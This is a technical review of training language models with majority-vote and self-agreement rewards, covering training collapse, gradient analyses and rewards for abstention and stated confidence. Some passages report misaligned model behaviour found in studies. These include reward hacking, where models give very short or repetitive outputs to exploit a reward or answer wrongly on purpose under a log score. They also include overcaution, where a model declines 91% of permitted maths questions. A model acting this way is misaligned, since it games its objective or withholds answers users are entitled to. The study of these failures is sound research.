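A label differs from the more likely answer only through sampling error, which shrinks as more samples are drawn. More samples therefore make labels more accurate if that answer is right and less accurate if it is wrong. Suppose 36 and 42 were the only possible answers and 36 had a probability of 0.375. A vote would return 36 about 24% of the time with seven samples, but only about 2% of the time with 63. Wang and colleagues' exponential bound on sampling error gives an upper limit of 14% for 63 samples, which holds here but is well above the actual probability.

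Over many questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the policy's more likely answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues show that this share stays in their bound on the trained model's error no matter how many samples or training questions they use. Their method updates more cautiously when the vote is close, but that can't remove it either. The split is less clean in practice than under the two-answer assumption, because when there are many possible answers and the wrong ones are scattered, a correct answer can win the vote with far less than half the samples.

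### How soon the collapse comes

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested how general the rise and fall is. In its main experiment, which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, majority-vote rewards at first matched or outperformed gold-label rewards on three benchmarks, but accuracy then fell while the vote reward kept rising. The researchers also tuned the temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five rewards based on the model's own outputs. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

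The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

The amount of data mattered more than most settings. In runs of 600 training steps, training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 questions and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The result held across three random selections of questions at each of the sizes 32, 128 and 512. At the end of training, the model trained on 32 questions had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original, about half that of the model trained on 512. The researchers suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise answers to particular questions without changing its general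 behaviour. The silent groups that Shafayat and colleagues describe would also limit the change. With 32 questions per step, the model saw each question in the smallest set 600 times, so its samples had ample time to agree and stop producing updates.

In a harder test, the researchers chose 32 questions on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every question, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. The model may have learned something useful from questions on which it grew more certain of wrong answers, but the paper reports no random-reward control for this run, and a Qwen model might have improved with random rewards too.

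The researchers also defined a measure of when collapse occurs. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of the vote's rewards that match the gold rewards, falls below 1%. Reward accuracy can fall this low only when nearly all the samples agree on wrong answers, because a wrong sample that disagreed with the majority would correctly receive a reward of 0. By then, the "lucky hits" that protect training early on have disappeared.

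Across seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on gold labels. The time to collapse predicted these gains better than pass@k did, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running ordinary training on all seven models. This could help a developer choose which model to train, but seven models is a small sample. With the fastest settings, three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so the measure may do little more than separate two groups. Measuring the collapse also requires some gold labels, because the paper defines reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with gold rewards. The paper describes the method as needing no gold labels, but this is true only of the training.

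### Why wrong votes can cancel

Training on the vote's labels can work even when many of them are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that the effect of wrong labels should be judged over a whole batch of questions rather than one question at a time, because each update adds up the gradients from the batch. A wrong label does harm only if its effect remains after the gradients are added together.

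The vote and the gold label give the same rewards wherever the majority is correct. The difference between the two batch updates therefore comes entirely from questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{vote} = (1-s)\,G_{gold} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage s only makes the step shorter, like a lower learning rate. The misdirection E⊥ changes where the model goes.

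Suppose a batch has B questions. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like √B, as the distance covered in a random walk does. The correct gradients partly share a direction, since many questions call for the same improvements in reasoning, so their sum eventually grows like B. The ratio of error to signal then shrinks like 1/√B. In full, if a share ε of the questions have wrong majorities, and the error and gold gradients have the same typical length, the relative size of the misdirection is

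$$R^2 = \varepsilon\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where ρ_e measures how far the errors from different questions point the same way, and ρ_g does the same for the gold gradients. Take ρ_g = 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority, and let half the majorities be wrong. With unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0), R is 0.29 for 256 questions and 0.05 for 10,000. If the errors are as well aligned as the gold gradients, R is 0.54 for 256 questions and never falls below 0.5, however large the batch.

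### Comparing the gradients

To measure this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. An update is the sum of these gradients weighted by the answers' advantages, so the researchers could compute the update under any reward from the same samples, without retraining the model.

They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates from different questions don't have a cosine of 1, because each contains noise from the choice of questions. So Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and compared vote with gold (X), gold with gold (Y) and vote with vote (Z), always across the halves. The corrected cosine is

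$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, which gives an estimate of about 1.00. The estimate can exceed 1 because of sampling error. It was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested, which came from the Qwen and Llama families.

In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Among 76 questions in Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch whose majority answer was wrong, the batch update based on majority votes still raised the expected gold reward on 82%, to a first approximation.

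In the clearest test, Wilson and colleagues took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and introduced errors by reversing some of them, either at random or by a rule that picked the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers.

| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random reversals | Corrected cosine, reversals by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

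The random column follows from simple algebra. If each 1-or-0 reward r flips with probability ε, its average becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, which leaves the gold advantages multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At a 20% error rate, the average update is 60% as long as the gold update and points in the same direction. Errors from reversing rewards by length don't cancel out, because they consistently favour short answers. When 30% of rewards are reversed this way, the update points slightly away from the gold direction. Reversing half the rewards at random leaves an average update of zero, so this theory doesn't explain Shao and colleagues' gains from random rewards.

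Real votes behaved like the random reversals, with a cosine of 0.997. Rewards with a systematic preference did slightly worse, such as 0.98 for a learned reward model and 0.90 for Intuitor's self-certainty. These comparisons exclude questions on which the samples were all correct or all wrong, because the gold update for them is zero. The vote can still reinforce wrong answers when all the samples are wrong. Adding the excluded questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine near 1 but raised the misdirection in a batch of 256 from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length.

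### Where gold labels still win

If updates from votes and from gold labels point the same way, training on either should give the same result. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with gold labels. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Training with votes produced about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64.

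Doubling the batch size did not close the gap, so noise within each batch is an unlikely cause. Small errors may instead accumulate from step to step. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between errors was 0.03. This is far below the 0.40 for gold gradients, but enough for the sum of the errors to grow slightly faster than a random walk.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model, from a family that improves even under random rewards, and that their runs were short. They measured raw gradients, although the optimiser rescales these before changing the weights. The vote run's entropy also rose sharply after step 15, and they did not analyse what followed. Their 26 steps of 256 questions make about 6,700 question visits. Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 visits, so Wilson and colleagues may have stopped just before a collapse would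 have begun.

### How far the two accounts agree

The sharpening account and the batch account agree that a wrong majority pushes its own question towards the wrong answer. They differ on how much this push matters, which depends on the experiment. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports training on 25 questions separately, with an entropy reward. The greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. But with one question per batch, no other questions can counteract a wrong label. The same paper reports training on six questions where the best-rewarded sample was mostly wrong, and the answers to two unseen questions went from wrong to right. The researchers chose those two after seeing them improve when trained on directly, so this is weak evidence about how often such transfer happens.

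Wilson and colleagues provide better evidence that TTRL's gains come from transfer between questions. Of 66 difficult test problems whose majority answer was wrong before vote training, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times the rate expected from resampling. But the gain in maj@64 was small compared with the gain in single-sample accuracy, as sharpening predicts. Most of the benefit comes from the model giving its existing majority answer more reliably, and a smaller part comes from transfer.

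The batch account may also explain why the eventual collapse is so severe. Early in training, the wrong answers are specific to their questions, so their errors largely cancel across a batch. As the policy becomes more uniform, the errors probably become more alike. Once the policy gives the same final answer to every question, the errors all point in the same direction, and a larger batch can't average them out. Nobody has yet measured the gradients through a full collapse, so this link between the accounts is plausible but untested.

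### Buying a few labels or checks

The simplest precaution is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with gold labels and stopped when accuracy on it peaked, which kept accuracy on the other test sets close to its best. They also delayed the collapse without using labels, by training only on the third of the questions where the largest share of samples agreed. Over three passes, this reached about the same accuracy as gold-label training on the whole set. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports a similar filter, since answers of medium frequency were a major source of wrong rewards.

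Another option is to take all the votes from the original model and never update them, so the policy can't earn rewards by changing the majority. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, the original model's labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's but delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Frozen labels therefore seem to make training more stable but slower.

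Gold labels can also replace the most harmful votes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the harm by the distance between the advantages from the gold label and those from the vote:

$$\text{CAG} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(A_i^{gold} - A_i^{vote}\big)^2}$$

They call this the corrective advantage gap. In the running example it is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight samples, because the vote penalises all three correct answers and rewards four wrong ones. If four samples said 42 and the other four gave different wrong answers, the gap would be 2.8. A gold label would then remove a harmful update, but there would be no correct answer to reinforce. If all eight said 42, the gap would be zero, because under either reward all eight samples would score the same and produce no update. Buying labels for questions that a model unanimously gets wrong therefore wastes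 money with this kind of training.

Computing the gap requires the label that the developer is deciding whether to obtain, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts the gap with two small classifiers. These use the model's internal states, the answer lengths and the split of the votes. CARE keeps the votes that look reliable, requests labels for the doubtful questions with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the questions, it consistently outperformed TTRL in mathematics and logic and came much closer to fully labelled training. The choice of questions mattered, because training still collapsed when the researchers used a limited number of labels on randomly chosen wrong votes.

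For some tasks, a check can replace the label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* recommends rewards from tools such as compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability doesn't depend on the model. It also tested having the model check its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is easier than finding one. The accuracy of the model's checks fell around step 200 and then recovered, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model succeeded with only one of them, so even an easy check depends on how well the model follows the checking instructions.

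## Teaching a model to report its uncertainty, from 2023

Rewarding agreement makes a model's samples agree, whether or not their shared answer is right. But disagreement is useful, because it can be a sign that a user should not rely on an answer. Researchers have used it to detect errors, and have trained models to leave out claims they are unsure of, decline questions they are unsure how to answer, or state how likely their answers are to be right.

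### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The software samples several answers to a question and clusters them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

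The software can estimate p(c | x), the probability of cluster c, by adding up the probabilities of the sampled texts in c or, as in *HalluScan* (2026), by using the cluster's share of the samples. In the running example, the shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 give an entropy of 0.97 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all eight samples agreed and 2.08 if they all differed. Small groups tend to underestimate it. If the policy's true probabilities matched these shares, estimates from groups of eight would average only 0.83 nats, partly because such groups often miss the rarest answer.

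In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts errors. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Asking the model worked better with larger models, so semantic entropy's lead may be smaller with current ones.

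The clustering can also separate answers that agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software treated these as two different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. If all eight samples answered 42, the entropy would be 0, the same as if all eight had answered 36.

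Semantic entropy rates a wrong answer as reliable if the model keeps repeating it. Later work, such as Tan and colleagues' tests on unanimous errors, confirmed that this is a serious limitation, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same criticism. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains the problem statistically. Semantic entropy captures the spread of answers under one given model, but not the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

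Rewording the question reveals some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. It uses "confabulation" for the errors that persist across wordings, which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the term.

Training can also make entropy harder to interpret. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, so entropy doesn't distinguish its refusals from facts it states confidently.

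### Preferring answers with consistent claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, scored each claim in a biography separately, because comparing whole texts reveals little about any one claim. They sampled several biographies of a person from a Llama model and had GPT-3.5 split each one into claims and turn every claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" They drew 20 answers to each question from Llama 1, used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score, and averaged the claim scores to score the biography. Every pair of biographies with different scores became a preference pair for DPO.

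They compared this with a version that checks the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pairs ranked by consistency | Pairs ranked by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 14.8 / 3.8 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
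| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 17.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 |

Ranking by consistency removed three quarters of the errors from Llama 1's biographies, but also nearly a quarter of the correct facts. The averaging probably explains part of this loss. If three claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, leaving out the third raises the average from 0.8 to 0.9, even if that claim is more likely true than false. The Wikipedia version removed errors without losing correct facts. On medical questions, consistency barely helped Llama 1.

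The Wikipedia version has an advantage in this comparison, because the same kind of check was used to label its training pairs and to count the errors. But human raters confirmed its improvement, putting the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies at 58% before and 85% after. The exact size of the gains is less certain, since the 2023 preprint gives error rates 58% and 40% below Llama-2-Chat's on the two tasks, while Tian and colleagues' 2024 conference version gives 53% and 50%.

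### When answering pays

Training on consistent claims makes a model omit what it is unsure of without telling the reader. Rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" at the right times is more direct. With an ordinary verifier, abstaining gets no more reward than a wrong guess, which, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, gives the model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain.

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward for giving it is

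$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.5, the penalty for an error is 1. A random sample in the running example has p = 0.375, so the expected reward for answering is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, and the model should abstain. With t = 0.25, the penalty is only a third, and the model should answer.

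The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than a wrong guess in a quiz. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) therefore proposes that tests state the threshold t in their instructions, with values such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for these values (the paper prints 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds). A model that knew its own chance of being right could then follow the same rule on every test, answering only when that chance exceeds t.

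### Rewarding abstention in a group

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO and the t = 0.5 version of this reward. Suppose sample 8 in the running example said "I don't know" instead of 12. The table compares the group's advantages under this reward with those under a reward that treats abstaining as an error.

| Samples | Abstaining counts as an error | Abstaining earns 0 |
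|---|---|---|
| Three that answer 36 | +1.29 | +1.21 |
| Four that answer 42 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| One that abstains | −0.77 | +0.13 |

The abstention earns slightly more than the group's average of −0.125, so training reinforces it a little. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, so GRPO applies the 50% threshold without anyone estimating p. The example contradicts Wei and colleagues' description of every group with a correct answer as discouraging abstention. If the other seven samples were all wrong, the abstention would have an advantage of +2.65, whereas under the ordinary reward the group would provide no training signal.

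The researchers trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the benchmark's test questions, with retrieved documents provided.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 53 |
| Abstaining counts as an error | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 59 |
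| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74 |

Training with the ordinary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The resulting model answered an additional 23.8% of the questions compared with TruthRL, for a net increase of 3.7 percentage points in correct answers and 20.1 points in wrong ones. About 16% of the extra answers were therefore correct, so abstaining was better if a wrong answer is as harmful as a correct one is helpful.

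### Can a model abstain too much?

A model could avoid all errors by never answering, and some methods come close to this. R-Tuning, an earlier approach, uses samples to find what a model doesn't know. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times, and if no answer is correct, supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reply "I don't know". After such training on CRAG, Qwen or Llama models abstained more appropriately on some factual benchmarks, but on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions and got only 2.4% right. The model without this training got 83.0% right. TruthRL declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, so training a model to abstain doesn't have to make it too cautious.

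The reward for abstaining determines how cautious the model becomes. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, an error −1, and abstaining a. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
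|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They recommend 0 because it gave the best score. But their score is the share right minus the share wrong, which assumes a threshold of 50%. A hospital might reasonably prefer the setting in the last row.

Training a model to abstain can still lose some correct answers. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL lowered the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over four benchmarks from 22.7% to 18.6%, while reducing wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%. Training can also make caution hard to reverse. If a policy abstains 90% of the time on a question, 43% of its groups of eight outputs contain only abstentions. Those groups provide no training signal, so the model can't learn from them that it can now answer the question.

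### Rewarding a stated confidence

Abstention gives the user only two possible signals, and the developer has to fix the threshold. A stated probability lets each user choose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

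$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Substituting q = p gives an expected reward of p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

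At p = 0.375, reporting a confidence of 0.375 earns 0.14 on average, and reporting a confidence of 1 earns −0.25. Answering under TruthRL's reward also earns −0.25 on average, because a confidence of 1 in RLCR likewise earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0 earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, just like abstaining in TruthRL. RLCR also lets the model report any confidence between 0 and 1.

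Some proper scoring rules would reward the model for being wrong on purpose. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that honestly stated a confidence of 0.375 would earn −0.29 on average, while one that gave a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. Rewarding calibration alone has the same flaw, which Damani and colleagues see as a risk in earlier methods.

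The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many answers would be uncertain. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
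|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but its error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09.

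The results in mathematics were more mixed. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at about the same accuracy, but a separate confidence model did equally well and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On other datasets, accuracy was 1.6 points lower with RLCR than with the correctness reward.

Stated confidences can also improve a vote. If four samples answered 42 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and three answered 36 with a confidence of 0.6 each, a vote weighted by confidence would favour 36 by 1.8 to 1.2. Damani and colleagues found that weighted votes beat ordinary ones on average over their seven datasets. But confidences in different answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 1, which can't be right when only one answer is correct.

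Work in 2026 varies the design. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rewards a small model for stating a confidence close to its probability of being correct. The software has to estimate that probability, for example from the share of correct samples in a group. If it instead used the absolute difference between the stated confidence q and each sample's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not), the expected difference for a model with a 0.375 probability of being correct would be 0.375 + 0.25q, and the model would do best by stating 0.

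### What correctness rewards do to calibration

Training with ordinary correctness rewards worsened calibration on unfamiliar datasets. The calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA, and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. On the training tasks the error fell, but only because the models were right more often. After training on HotpotQA, the model's error on that task was 0.37, equal to the share of questions it got wrong. A model that claimed certainty every time would have the same error. The model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

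This agrees with two other results. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration of base models' answer frequencies. In the TruthRL experiments, the ordinary reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero. The three results concern different signals (stated confidence, answer frequency and refusals), and most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. But all three are what one would expect when the reward gives no credit for expressing doubt.

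Agreement rewards do more direct damage to detectors that rely on semantic entropy. Over five rounds of voting on the running example, semantic entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.04 nats, so a detector would classify 42 as reliable although it is still wrong. EMPO explicitly trains the model to have low semantic entropy. An ideal RLCR policy would also give the same answer every time, since it always picks the answer most likely to be correct, but its stated confidence would still show the uncertainty.

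### Entropy weights within a group

Uncertainty can also change how strongly each sample counts in training, without the model reporting anything. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, call their version entropy-guided policy optimisation (EGPO). It measures a sample's uncertainty H_i by its average negative log-probability per token, and compares this with the group's average:

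$$\hat w_i = \frac{\bar H}{H_i}$$

The software limits this weight to between 1 and 2 for correct samples and between 0.8 and 1 for wrong ones, then multiplies the sample's GRPO advantage by it. A correct sample with half the average uncertainty counts double. A wrong sample with the same uncertainty gets the full penalty, and a wrong sample with 1.5 times the average gets 80% of it. When all the samples are wrong, EGPO penalises each one instead of leaving the group without a training signal.

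With 16 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.6% on MATH-500 after EGPO training, compared with 80.8% after GRPO. EGPO also made uncertainty a better indicator of wrong answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average uncertainty of wrong samples was 0.048 higher than that of correct ones after EGPO, and 0.011 higher after GRPO. Before training, correct samples had the higher average uncertainty.

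These results are mostly about accuracy, and a wider gap doesn't make any stated probability correct. The paper also gives two different figures for EGPO's MATH-500 score with the smaller model, 74.0% in one table and 76.4% in another. None of the ablations drops the groups in which every sample is wrong, so they don't show whether penalising those groups helps. Xiong and colleagues had found that dropping such groups was the most useful change for their Llama model.

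### Is sample frequency a measure of confidence?

One objection is that the share of samples giving an answer describes the sampling process, not the chance that the answer is true. For example, lowering the temperature makes samples agree more without teaching the model anything. Ding found weak correlations between agreement and correctness, which supports the objection.

A rough ranking of answers by reliability is enough for some purposes. Tian and colleagues needed to know only which of two biographies was more reliable, and a detector only has to rank doubtful answers above safe ones. Neither use requires 70% agreement to mean a 70% chance of being right. A developer who does need probabilities can correct the agreement scores by comparing them with accuracy on labelled questions, though the correction may not carry over to other subjects or sampling temperatures.

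RLCR avoids the problem by training the stated confidence against gold labels. The model can therefore learn even when all its samples give the same wrong answer, a case in which ordinary GRPO gets no training signal. If all eight samples wrongly answer 42 but one states a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.4, their rewards are −0.81 and −0.16, so training favours the lower confidence. On a new question, the model has to estimate its confidence without a label, and the calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets shows that the estimate is often inaccurate.
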